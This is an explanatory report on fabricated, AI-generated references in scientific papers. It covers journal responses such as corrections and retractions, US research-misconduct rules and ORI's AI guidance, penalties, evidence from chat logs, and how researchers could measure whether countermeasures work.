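| *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* | 5 | November 2025 | No update by 4 November 2026 |

In early 2026, Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited his work. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported the reference on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers, and in March the journal corrected it to cite the preprint. One author told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference, that it was added inadvertently during drafting, and that it didn't affect the paper's conclusions.

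Waite's 12 missing references were in a Springer Nature journal article on mental health care after bowel diversion surgery, written by the psychologist who said she had sent in the wrong draft. She gave Retraction Watch a replacement list of 21 sources, of which the reporters could verify only four, and then another list of 25, all apparently real. She told the reporters that she had changed only the references and that every claim in the article stood. In March 2026 Springer Nature said it was looking into the matter under COPE's guidance, and no later outcome seems to be public.

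Muhammad Azam, a researcher in Lahore, noticed that a World Bank report on obesity in South Asia cited journals he knew to be suspect. In *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* (2025), Retraction Watch reporters identified 14 nonexistent academic references in the report. They also couldn't find or verify at least 14 of the 32 policy documents and news articles they sampled. The World Bank took the report down nine months after publishing it and promised to republish it with a note describing any corrections. Three of the four authors worked at the World Bank, and none of the four explained how the references got in.

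The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* did more than any guideline seems to ask. On 31 March 2026 the editor wrote to the six scholars whom a paper had falsely cited, apologised, and told them about the paper's retraction. One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, praises the editor's care in Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) and suspects that most such citations are never discovered.

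In the other three cases, an editor of the journal was among the authors. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* is about an editorial on academic freedom that two coeditors and a deputy editor published in their own journal in May 2026. Some references credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written. The editorial also paraphrased a real article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but attributed the passage to a nonexistent paper by someone else. Deleting that reference would still have left Baak's team without credit.

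The publisher, Taylor & Francis, handled the case itself. It asked the authors for details so it could verify the references, found that their answers didn't resolve the problem, and retracted the editorial six months after publication, Retraction Watch reported.

The Polish journal *Biology of Sport* chose a milder remedy for two soccer papers by its editor-in-chief, one with two nonexistent references and the other with 16. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*, the editor denied using AI and said he would correct the papers. A PubPeer commenter had objected that the unverifiable references related to substantial portions of the work. The different outcomes could be justified, because a soccer study may have sound player data even if some of its references don't exist, whereas an opinion piece has little besides its sources. Still,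 someone other than the editor-in-chief should decide, given COPE's exception for conflicts of interest.

A paper in *DARU*, a Springer Nature journal, criticised PubPeer as open to misuse, and PubPeer's users soon looked up the paper's references. One was a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* quotes an author who said he had asked ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes. The journal's editor-in-chief is also an author of the paper. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* reported in November 2026 that the journal still hadn't updated the paper, although an editor could check in an afternoon whether five papers exist.

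### How often journals act, and how long they take

A reader checked each of these papers, but most affected papers haven't been checked. In February 2026, Topaz's group compared its 2,810 papers with the Retraction Watch Database and other sources. Retraction Watch reported that publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of them, so at most 56 had a notice of any kind. Nobody seems to have repeated the count since.

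The figure shows that journals rarely find nonexistent references in their own back issues. It doesn't show that publishers ignored complaints. At the time of the count, most journals had probably never heard that their papers were affected, because Topaz's group published its audit three months later, in May. Some of the papers were also only weeks old. The group recommends that publishers screen everything they have already published.

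*Nature*'s reporters estimated from 65 cases they had confirmed by hand that more than 110,000 of the 7 million publications from 2025 might contain invalid references. The five publishers whose work they sampled said they would investigate the cases the reporters had found.

There seems to be no published figure for how many retractions were due to AI-generated content or nonexistent references. The Retraction Watch Database, which anyone can download, lists one or more reasons for each retraction, and analysts group them by keyword. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), from the publisher MDPI, does this for 2025 retractions and notes ethical breaches associated with generative AI. The reliability of these keywords depends on the quality of the retraction notices.

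Many notices are vague. Of the 335 that Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan studied, 127 gave no precise reason and cited one or more items from a general list, such as compromised peer review or inappropriate citations. Only two mentioned that the authors had admitted using AI. The low number is unsurprising because the largest group of papers dated from 2022, before almost anyone had ChatGPT, and it is weak evidence of what more recent notices contain. Chescheir complained to Retraction Watch that some notices state only that the journal has retracted the paper.

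Notices can also be wrong about AI. The X-ray journal, for example, had to correct its notice about tortured phrases. A search of the database for AI would include such mistakes, and it would miss a paper with twenty nonexistent references if the journal retracted it for compromised peer review without mentioning the references. Because vague notices are so common, a count based on these codes would probably be too low.

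According to Retraction Watch, 20,784 papers had comments on PubPeer before their journals retracted them, about a third of all retractions since the site opened in 2012. The median time from the first comment to the retraction was 10 months. For the about 2,500 papers that received an expression of concern, the median time from the first comment to that notice was 11 months. An expression of concern is supposed to warn readers during an inquiry, so it should appear much sooner than a retraction.

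These medians cover every kind of problem, including manipulated images and suspicious data, which take longer to investigate than a nonexistent reference. Journals also may not see a PubPeer comment when it appears. But the medians include only papers that eventually got a notice, not those whose journals never acted or are still deciding, so the typical wait after a complaint is longer than 10 months.

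Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan measured from publication instead and found a median of 550 days to retraction, with a range from 41 days to more than seven years. Papers that stayed up longer before retraction had more citations (correlation 0.4), which is one reason to act quickly.

### Whether to retract or correct

Bauchner and Rivara, the two former medical journal editors, would retract every paper with a nonexistent reference. They argue that retraction is a deterrent and that people who agree to be authors take responsibility for the whole paper. Topaz and David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, would base the decision on the reference's role and retract the paper if the reference supports its results. If the reference is incidental, Topaz would generally correct the paper.

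Suppose a clinical trial report cites 60 works, and a sentence in the introduction about how many people have the disease cites a paper that doesn't exist. Bauchner and Rivara would retract the report. Doctors and reviewers would lose sound results from patients who volunteered for the trial, over a sentence that has nothing to do with whether the drug worked. Topaz and Resnik would have the authors find a real source or delete the sentence, and the journal would publish a correction. Correction is better for readers, as long as the editor has checked the other 59 references.

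The best argument for retracting anyway is that a nonexistent reference proves the authors didn't read what they cited. Several readers made this argument in comments on Retraction Watch's story, and one said that such a paper deserves no trust at all. But authors have long cited works they haven't read. Tay mentions a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. If unread references were enough for retraction, journals would have to retract most of the literature. Another reader accepted this and wanted journals to also retract papers that miscite real works.

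Topaz's audit includes a paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, and he and the two editors would all retract it. Under Resnik's test, the case for retraction is less certain. If the paper reports a laboratory experiment and all 18 references are in the introduction and discussion, the measurements could still be correct. But authors who let that many through almost certainly didn't read their own paper closely, and an editor has no reason to assume that they took more care with the data.

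The number of nonexistent references therefore matters as well as their role, because it is evidence of how the authors worked. If 18 of 30 references don't exist, an editor could reasonably retract the paper unless the authors produce the raw data and show how the list went wrong. If the problem is one or two incidental references, the editor could reasonably issue a correction unless the check turns up something else. Authors often say that the research itself is sound. The corresponding author of a paper in the *Journal of Academic Ethics* told Retraction Watch (2025) that the team had used ChatGPT to generate the references but that the data were real. A Hong Kong professor made a similar defence of a paper whose lead author, a doctoral student, had used AI for the references without verifying them, and the journal stood by the paper, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with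 fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). Such a defence is worth accepting only if the editor has seen the data.

Retracting every affected paper would also be impractical. In Topaz's audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had only one or two nonexistent references. If *Nature*'s estimate is right, more than 110,000 papers from 2025 have an invalid reference. Retracting them all would mean nearly twice as many retractions as all journals issued between October 2012 and November 2026. If most retracted papers had reliable findings and one bad reference, readers would learn much less from a retraction.

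COPE's rule that undisclosed AI involvement is grounds for retraction is stricter than Topaz's position. Read literally, it means an author who used a chatbot on the reference list without declaring it could have the paper retracted over a mistake in one incidental reference, while an author who made the same mistake but declared the chatbot would get a correction.

Nobody in this debate defends quietly replacing a fabricated reference. Hosseini told Naddaf and Quill that a journal must publish a correction even if the findings are unaffected and the authors disclosed their AI use. Cabanac, who compared a paper with such citations to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts", wants journals to publish an expression of concern at once, then decide whether to correct or retract the paper.

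Correction works badly when most of a paper's references are false. In the bowel surgery article, a correction would replace nearly all the references and leave the text unchanged. The author says she drew every claim from published work, which may be true, but the editor can't know whether the 25 new sources support the claims without sending the article out for review again. Retracting the article and publishing a reviewed replacement would be clearer for readers. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* recently did something similar with a trial of Long COVID treatments. It retracted the paper because the authors hadn't reported the dose of one drug, and published a new version the same day.

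### What remains after a retraction

A retraction notice goes on the journal's own copy of the paper, but other copies don't change. People had downloaded the World Bank's report 133 times before the bank removed it, and their copies carry no warning. If the biologist posted the manuscript on arXiv before submitting it, that version will stay the same unless the author or arXiv acts. When a paper is taken down completely, as the World Bank's was, someone who finds a citation to it can no longer see what was wrong, which is a good reason to follow ICMJE and keep the paper up with a label.

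Papers that relied on the retracted work also remain. The flyingpenguin blog post *Integrity Breach* (2026) describes an influential study of ChatGPT in education, published in May 2025 and retracted by its journal in April 2026. By then it had 504 citations, 262 of them in Springer Nature's own journals. Nobody accused that study of having nonexistent references, but papers that cited a study with such references would remain in the same way. COPE says that journals should consider retracting a systematic review if its conclusions rely on retracted or corrected work, so in principle one retraction should lead editors to check other papers, but this depends on someone telling them about it.

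Just over half of the 335 retracted papers in Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan's study had more citations than the average for similar publications. The researchers take this as a sign of lasting influence, although the citation counts also include citations from before the retractions. Warning readers about a paper can also add to its citations. One reader pointed out on Retraction Watch that the letter reporting Topaz's audit cites an affected article, which gave that article its first citation.

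Nonexistent works are harder to remove from the scholarly record than the papers that cite them. If Google Scholar has created an entry for one, retracting a single paper that cites it may not delete the entry, because other papers may cite it too. The journal that retracted the paper also cannot stop other authors from copying the reference.

These references can also credit scholars with work they never did. John Skrentny, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, learned that the education editorial had cited him for an article in a journal he had never submitted anything to. Few people in that position will get a letter like the one Richardson received, and most will find out from a citation alert or a colleague, if at all.

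Topaz's group wants indexing services to attach integrity flags to references, so that a warning appears wherever the reference does. It also wants research integrity databases to record nonexistent references. An editor could then see that another journal had already failed to find a cited work, and a reference checker could treat the work's Google Scholar entry as suspect. Services would have to apply the flags carefully, because a real paper in an obscure journal could otherwise be wrongly flagged in every reference list that includes it.

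## Misconduct investigations and penalties for researchers

When an editor writes to an author's university about a suspicious paper, the university has to decide whether the author committed research misconduct. If NIH or another part of the US Public Health Service (PHS) paid for the work, the university follows a federal rule, 42 CFR Part 93. Under this rule, presenting invented data as real measurements is misconduct, but citing a nonexistent paper in an introduction usually isn't.

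HHS rewrote the rule in September 2024, and the new version took effect for all institutions on 1 January 2026, according to CITI Program, a research ethics training provider. In the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, HHS listed AI among the developments behind the revision, but as a tool for detecting falsified images. ORI did not publish guidance on misconduct cases involving generative AI until 14 August 2026.

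### The federal test

The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) reproduces the parts of the rule that a university has to satisfy before it can find misconduct:

- The researcher fabricated, falsified or plagiarised something in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research.
- This was a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
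- The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- A preponderance of the evidence supports the allegation, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. It doesn't cover every false statement in a paper, so many AI cases depend on whether the false material counts as data.

Accepted practice depends partly on the field and partly on the funder. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, an analysis by the consultancy Ankura, points out that the policies of PHS funding agencies now help define it. The biologist who had a chatbot draft most of an NIH application could therefore be departing from accepted practice even if everyone else in the department does the same. That departure alone isn't misconduct, because the university would still have to show fabrication, falsification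 or plagiarism.

State of mind is often the hardest part to establish. The 2005 version of the rule did not define "intentionally", "knowingly" or "recklessly". Under the new version, people act intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of it, and recklessly if they propose, perform, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

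The words "known risk" set a high bar for cases of carelessness. ORI tells universities that showing a researcher departed from accepted practice, or should have taken more care, isn't enough unless the researcher knew of the risk in the particular circumstances. A university also can't find that someone acted both recklessly and knowingly.

Committees use emails, file metadata, successive drafts and interviews to judge whether errors were deliberate. Evidence of a motive can help, such as a referee's demand for a stronger result, and so can a pattern of errors that favor the author's hypothesis. If ten independent honest mistakes were each equally likely to help or hurt the hypothesis, the chance that all ten would help it would be about one in a thousand.

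**The burden of proof** is on the university. Researchers who claim honest error have to support the claim, but the university must also consider any evidence of honest error it finds itself. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) advises committees to ask whether the mistake is scientifically plausible, whether the researcher's other papers and grant applications contain similar ones, and whether the researcher tried to correct it. Someone who readily admits a mistake but doesn't try to explain it is less convincing than someone who can show how it happened.

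A university has 90 days to complete an inquiry unless circumstances justify a longer one. It can't find misconduct at that stage or decide what the researcher intended. If the allegation may have substance, a full investigation follows, and the rule allows 180 days for it.

### ORI's guidance on generative AI

According to Ankura, ORI's August 2026 guidance applies the existing test regardless of which tool the researcher used. ORI did not create a new offence for AI.

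A committee can't base a finding on an AI-text detector alone, because even a correct score shows only that a chatbot wrote some text, not that any of the data are false. It can use a score as a lead, but then has to establish from records, witnesses and other evidence whether the author conducted the research as reported. ORI makes the same point about proof in its summary of the guidance.

Ankura adds that investigation committees must include people with suitable scientific expertise, and may also need an AI specialist if the case involves a detector. ORI warns that plagiarism software may miss copied material in AI-generated text, so committees should not rely on it too much. If they suspect plagiarism in such a text, they may have to compare it with likely sources by hand.

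Disclosing AI use may help researchers defend themselves against some allegations, because it shows that they weren't hiding how they produced the work. But a committee can still find misconduct if their use of AI departs significantly from accepted practice. For example, a declaration that "we used ChatGPT to prepare the tables" would not excuse a table of invented measurements presented as laboratory results. Openly labelled simulated data is different, because readers know that nobody measured it.

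Citing nonexistent references is misconduct only in some cases. Fabrication concerns data or results, so ORI would count an invented citation as fabrication only when the references serve as data, as they may in a literature review.

This is narrower than NIH's language a year earlier. In the July 2025 notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH warned that AI use may result in "plagiarism, fabricated citations, or other kinds of research misconduct", which implies that any fabricated citation is misconduct. ORI's reading fits the rule better. NIH's policies can help show what accepted practice is, but they can't make an incidental reference count as data.

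### Whether references are data

David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that citations can function as data, and that inventing them can then be misconduct. The case for this is clearest in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Suppose fifteen real trials find that a drug lowers a pain score by 2 points on average, and the authors add five nonexistent trials with an average of 6 points. If every trial has equal weight, the pooled effect becomes

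(15 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 20 = 3

The five invented trials make the review overstate the drug's effect by half, which does the same harm as inventing patients in a single trial. The rule also supports this view, since it defines the research record as the data or results "that embody the facts resulting from scientific inquiry" and lists journal articles among its examples.

The same reasoning could apply outside reviews. If a team modelling an epidemic takes its infection rate from a nonexistent paper, the number goes into the calculation, and it makes little difference whether the team invented the paper or the rate. A narrative review, which describes a field without pooling any numbers, is harder to classify. Its conclusions rest on the works it cites, but removing one of a hundred may not change them.

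The opposing view is that failing to check a chatbot's references is reckless in itself. Its supporters can point out that warnings about invented references are widespread and that looking up forty titles takes little more than an hour. They can add that many authors sign a statement that they reviewed the AI's output, so anyone who signs without checking has at least been warned of the risk.

This view has two problems under the federal test. The university has to show that this particular author knew of the risk, and an author who has used a recent model for months without finding a bad reference may sincerely believe there is no risk. More importantly, recklessness is only one part of the test, and proving that the author was reckless about the reference list doesn't establish that references count as data.

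The view is more persuasive when an author has already seen the chatbot invent references. The psychologist whose redrafts kept gaining invented references said she had deleted some of them, so she knew the risk. She may not have been indifferent to it, though, because she also said she had sent the wrong draft. A committee could test that explanation by comparing the drafts and their dates.

Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard, three lawyers, discuss *ORI v. Kreipke* (2018) in *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*. The ruling was that an author could be liable for recklessly permitting false material to appear in a publication, even without having created it. The case was decided under the old rule, which didn't define recklessness, so a university would now also have to show that the author knew of the risk.

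### Three cases under the test

The biologist's two nonexistent references are in the introduction and support general statements about a disease. They aren't data or results, so the federal case probably ends there, however careless the biologist was. The university can still act under its own rules, which may be broader than the federal definition, as Northwestern's are. Under Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*, credible allegations of using AI to fabricate data or plagiarise go to the Office of Research Compliance, while other AI complaints may go to the sponsor or the researcher's college.

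**A review article built on nonexistent studies.** Suppose the biologist also publishes a review that reports an average effect across 30 drug trials, 12 of which don't exist. The trials are the review's data, so the invented ones can count as fabrication. The biologist should also have obtained and read every trial report, so including nonexistent trials is a significant departure from accepted practice.

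The biologist's state of mind would decide the case. If a chatbot both found the trials and extracted their results, the biologist may have believed that all 30 were real. The committee would ask for the downloaded papers, the search results and the notes on why each trial qualified. If these records exist only for the 18 real trials, the biologist probably noticed that the other 12 were missing and used them anyway. If there are no records, the biologist may have trusted the chatbot with the whole job, and the committee would need evidence that the biologist knew it might invent trials.

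If a biologist asks a chatbot for plausible growth measurements from 60 cell cultures and reports them as experimental results, that is fabrication, and it would be hard to do by accident. The investigating committee needs to show that no experiment produced the numbers, but it doesn't need to prove that they came from a chatbot. Its evidence can include missing instrument files, no orders for cells, or freezer records that don't match the reported experiment.

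An unfinished table can be more ambiguous. If the authors can produce real measurements and forgot to replace the chatbot's sample numbers, they made an honest error, though the journal still has to correct the paper.

| Part of the test | Stray reference | Review of nonexistent studies | Invented dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated data or results | Probably not | Yes, if the studies are the review's data | Yes |
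| Significant departure | Doubtful for one or two | Yes, if the authors didn't read the studies | Yes |
| State of mind | Usually careless | Reckless if they knew the risk and ignored it | Usually intentional |
| Most useful evidence | Drafts and chat logs | Downloaded papers and search records | Instrument files and raw data |
| Likely federal result | No finding | Possible finding | Finding |

### Findings and penalties

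ORI issues about ten misconduct findings in a typical year, Travis reports. With two weeks left in 2025, it had issued two, the fewest since at least 2006. It issued three in 2021, which it blamed on the pandemic and staffing problems. Former ORI director Kathy Partin once said that findings are a poor measure of the office's work because some cases end with no finding and others close for different reasons.

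ORI has since published further findings. In February 2026, it found that a University of Oklahoma researcher had faked data in two grant applications, and it imposed three years of supervision, according to PolicyRisk's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2026). *ORI Updates*, the office's news page, also lists a finding against a former postdoctoral fellow over one draft manuscript and two progress reports to NIH. Neither summary mentions AI.

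At the National Science Foundation (NSF), an inspector general reviews universities' investigations and recommends action to the agency. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2025 to March 2026 describes three misconduct cases, none of them involving AI-generated references:

- A graduate student plagiarised two code files and fabricated results in an unpublished dissertation.
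- A lead researcher falsified, fabricated or plagiarised material in four papers and a preprint. The university found 16 instances and judged the researcher at least reckless, and the inspector general later accepted the researcher's defence against one plagiarism allegation.
- Another graduate student confessed to manipulating images before the university's investigation began and said that the raw data had been erased.

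In the same six months, NSF made one misconduct finding, against a researcher who had plagiarised, fabricated and falsified data in nine proposals. NSF barred the researcher from federal funding for three years. For six years, the researcher may not review for NSF or advise it, and must provide certifications and assurances about the integrity of any work submitted. The inspector general had described the case in its previous report, so NSF took at most a year to act on it, not counting the university's investigation.

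In that case, the inspector general recommended the three-year ban, and NSF adopted all of the office's recommendations. In the three newer cases, the inspector general recommended only "appropriate" action. Cohen Seglias' *After Misconduct, Debar, Retrain?* reports that the office has stopped recommending specific sanctions because of staffing. Paul Thaler, a partner at the law firm, thinks outcomes will change little because NSF always had the final say, but he accepts that the change may reduce transparency. Outsiders can no longer compare the penalty NSF chose with the one its investigators thought the conduct deserved.

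In the best-documented recent case at a university, which was not a misconduct proceeding, Dartmouth College's president appointed a committee on 25 September 2026 to examine the provost's use of AI in published writing. An AI detector had flagged that writing (Williams, 2026, *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing*). The committee read the logs of the provost's chats with Claude through Dartmouth's account, according to Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), and did not use a detector.

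According to the logs, the provost asked Claude to correct a chemistry manuscript's files, alter a figure and check a ChatGPT-written reply to reviewers. The journal required authors to disclose such use, but the paper had no disclosure. The provost said the publisher's requirement was recent, but the committee found that it had been in place since at least 2023. During the review, the provost wrote to the journal to disclose the use of ChatGPT but did not mention Claude.

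The committee reported on 27 October that the provost had broken the rules of at least one publication, had not been forthcoming, and had fallen short of three Dartmouth policies. The provost resigned the next day (Palmer, 2026, *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use*). The process took 33 days. A federal case could hardly move that fast, but the committee didn't have to prove fabrication or determine the provost's intent. It also examined only a selection of at least 30 publications and recommended no discipline.

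An associate dean at the University of Hong Kong stepped down in December 2025 over the paper with unverified AI references, which its journal had defended. The associate dean was a senior author, but a doctoral student had prepared the reference list.

Sweden's and Denmark's laws set a different threshold, covering fabrication, falsification and plagiarism that researchers commit intentionally or through gross negligence. That could make it easier to penalise authors who never thought about the risk, but only if invented references count as fabrication there. Sweden's national committee dismissed the complaint alleging invented references in the Umeå professor's book. China's main funder of basic research, the National Natural Science Foundation, publishes the names of researchers it penalises and often bars them from applying for funding for several years.

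### Missing chat logs

In a conventional case, most of the evidence is in the laboratory or on the university's computers. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025) lists what a university may need to secure, including copies of hard drives, notebooks, shared equipment, software files, and orders and results from outside facilities. Ankura points out that evidence of AI use may instead be in a personal account, a browser session or a chat history that no longer exists.

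Dartmouth's committee could read the provost's Claude logs because the college ran the account. The provost handed over a college laptop but didn't provide logs from personal chatbot accounts, and the committee warned that its findings might have been different or fuller with those logs.

Under the federal rule, a university can treat the destruction of records as evidence of misconduct if it shows that the researcher destroyed them deliberately after learning of the allegations. It can also treat a refusal to provide records as evidence if the researcher claims to have them. Neither provision covers an author who cleared a chat history months before anyone complained, or one who truthfully says that a free account did not save the chats.

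It's also unclear how much of a chat history counts as a research record. A conversation that produced a paper's data table seems to qualify, because the table is presented as a result of scientific inquiry. One that only changed the wording of an introduction fits the definition less well, though the university may still need it as evidence of how a false reference got into the paper.

If AI logs are lost, a university may be unable to prove misconduct, and an honest author may be unable to disprove it. ORI has not specified which AI-related materials researchers should keep, so Ankura advises universities to decide when to preserve prompts, outputs, uploaded files and details of the model used.

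In *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, Spector-Bagdady, of the University of Michigan, argues for setting standards in advance because intent is so difficult to establish afterwards. Advance standards also help preserve evidence. A laboratory that requires members to use an institutional account for research will have logs to show an investigator, while one that asks for records only after a complaint will depend on what each person saved. These logs can protect an honest researcher, but they reduce privacy because the employer can read the conversations.

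### Shared authorship

If a paper has five authors, the university may have to judge each one's state of mind separately. Under the federal rule, it must notify each accused researcher in writing and give them only the allegations that concern them. The student who pasted in a chatbot's references, the supervisor who approved the manuscript without reading the list and the statistician who never saw it may each have a different defence.

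Journals and arXiv hold every author responsible for a paper, but this doesn't settle a misconduct case, because an author can accept responsibility without knowing that part of the paper might be false. The *Kreipke* ruling gives universities a way to pursue a senior author who lets false material through, but they still have to show what that author knew.

Investigations also take longer when a paper's authors work at several universities, which may have to run a joint proceeding, share records and agree on who leads it. According to its document list, ORI published guidance on cases involving multiple institutions in December 2025 and separate guidance on cases involving multiple respondents in May 2026.

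### Staff shortages and confidentiality

Federal offices have had fewer people to review what universities send them. Retraction Watch (2025) reported departures at ORI and the NSF inspector general's office in February 2025, during the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. ORI's staff page listed two dozen people that March, and ORI later took the page down. NSF's budget request for 2026 would cut the inspector general's funding by 26%, from $24.41 million to $18 million. That office also has to audit grants and investigate crimes in Antarctica.

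The reports that inspectors general across the government send to Congress twice a year have also taken longer to become public. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that reports for the second half of fiscal year 2025 took 106 days, compared with an average of 53 days from 2020 to 2024. A 43-day government shutdown probably caused part of the delay.

Confidentiality makes the remaining record hard to interpret. HHS publishes the names of researchers it sanctions, but NSF and its inspector general identify neither the people nor their universities, according to Report on Research Compliance (2022), a trade newsletter. Outsiders would learn that an NSF case began with a chatbot only if the inspector general mentioned it in a summary of a few sentences. Cases that universities close before an investigation, such as one about a reference in an introduction, may never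 become public.

The lack of AI cases in these reports is therefore weak evidence that there are none. A university that received a complaint in September 2025 and used the full 90 days for an inquiry and 180 days for an investigation would have finished around June 2026, and ORI's review would come after that. The steep rise in nonexistent references came mostly in 2025 and early 2026, so any resulting cases would only now be reaching the federal offices. ORI evidently expects the problem to last, since its 2026 research awards include a project on AI-generated fake citations.

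## Which measures have reduced fabricated content

Nobody has yet shown that any measure has lowered the share of nonexistent references in the scientific literature. Reference checks have kept some papers with such references out of particular conferences, and a randomised experiment found that banning AI changed how some reviewers worked. Most of the other evidence consists of counts of AI-written text or submissions, which can fall even if fabrication does not.

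### What would show that a measure works

To tell whether a measure reduced fabricated content, a researcher needs the share of papers or references affected before and after it began, not just the number. arXiv's monthly submissions doubled in two years, so the number of nonexistent references there could double even if authors were as careful as before.

The researcher also has to use the same tool for both measurements. After finding that errors in reading PDFs had caused the untraceable references in an audit of survey papers, İlter also withdrew the claim that their rate had reached a kind of equilibrium. A conference that audited one year's papers from PDFs and the next year's from source files could report a large improvement even if the rate of fabricated references had stayed the same.

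Other things change while a measure is in force, so the researcher also needs a comparison group that isn't subject to the measure. Suppose Journal A starts checking references in January and Journal B doesn't, and each publishes 1,000 papers a year.

| Share of papers with a nonexistent reference | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal A, with the check | 2% | 3% | +1 point |
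| Journal B, without it | 2% | 5% | +3 points |

On its own figures, Journal A got worse. But Journal B's rate rose by three points over the same period, and Journal A would probably have reached 5% too if it had done nothing. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

(3 − 2) − (5 − 2) = −2 percentage points

The method assumes that the two journals would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly test this by seeing whether the two rates moved together in earlier years. The assumption often fails when a journal adopts a check after an unusually bad year, because the next year would probably have been better anyway.

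Better AI models are another reason to have a comparison group. Newer models invent fewer references, so the rate of fabricated references could fall even at a journal that did nothing. Researchers who only compared the rates before and after a new rule would credit the rule with that improvement.

Publication delay can hide a rule's effect. If a journal takes eight months to publish a manuscript, a rule that began in January first affects papers that appear in September. Comparing papers published that spring with those from the previous autumn would show no effect even if the rule worked perfectly. Counting papers by submission date avoids the problem.

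Authors moving to other journals are the hardest thing to allow for. In the example, Journal A published 30 affected papers in the second year and Journal B published 50. Suppose each would have published 40 without the check, and the check merely sent ten careless authors from A to B. The calculation still gives an effect of two percentage points, but the two journals together publish 80 affected papers with or without the check. Only a count that covers both journals would show this.

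### Disclosure rules

In the largest test of journal policies, He and Bu estimated the share of AI text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published from January 2021 to June 2025, and compared journals with and without an AI policy. The share rose steeply from 2023 in both groups, and the monthly growth rates did not differ significantly. The same was true within broad fields, within English-speaking and other countries, and at journals with high and low levels of open access. Three other ways of detecting AI text gave similar results.

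He and Bu compared journals with and without AI policies, but they didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they couldn't compare papers from before and after. They recorded only which journals had a policy in January 2025 and again that October. A journal that adopted its policy in December 2024 would count as having one throughout, although it published nearly all its 2023 and 2024 papers without one. If many journals adopted policies late, the two groups would look alike even if the policies worked. He and Bu conclude that policies have largely failed to restrain AI use, but acknowledge that the effects may not yet have reached published papers.

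A bigger problem is that the study measures AI use, which most of these policies permit. A journal that lets authors draft with a chatbot if they disclose it isn't trying to reduce the amount of AI text. Even if every author followed the policy, AI text could grow as fast there as at a journal with no policy.

A fairer test of a disclosure rule is whether authors disclose their AI use, and few do. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, 76 disclosed AI use in writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but by then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

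Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with AI policies, but about 70% of all the journals in the study had a policy. If the full-text sample had a similar mix, we would expect roughly two-thirds of disclosures to come from journals with policies even if the policies made no difference to disclosure.

The true disclosure rate is probably higher than 0.1%, because some journals ask for the declaration in places that He and Bu didn't search. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) gives a higher figure for its own journals, but even there, fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although disclosure is mandatory. This figure comes from *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), which summarises a report in *Nature*.

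None of these figures measures fabrication. An author who declares using a chatbot counts as a success for disclosure even if the paper cites two nonexistent references. A study could test the effect on fabrication by comparing the rates of nonexistent references at journals with and without policies, before and after each policy began, but no such study seems to exist.

### What moderation and peer review let through

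Zhao and colleagues estimated how well arXiv's moderation and journals' safeguards worked before automatic reference checks became common. They used a leak rate, the share of nonexistent references that get past a given check.

Among 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv moderators had rejected, the share of references that were nonexistent had reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderators still let through an estimated 78.8% of all nonexistent references, because they accept far more manuscripts than they reject.

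If the ratio of 4.5 held throughout, the rejected manuscripts contained only about 6% of all references but 21% of the nonexistent ones. Moderation removed far more of them than chance would, although moderators weren't checking reference lists. They presumably rejected papers for other faults that tend to go with bad references, so a competent-looking paper with two nonexistent references would usually get through.

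Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained in the published versions. Editors and reviewers therefore removed at most about 15%, and possibly fewer, because authors may have removed some on their own.

Someone might combine the two rates. Of 100 nonexistent references in manuscripts sent to a preprint server, about 79 would pass moderation, and 85.3% of those, about 67, would reach a journal:

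100 × 0.788 × 0.853 ≈ 67

This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different systems and no group of papers went through both. The first rate is for arXiv, which mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The second is for biology preprints that had already passed bioRxiv's own screening.

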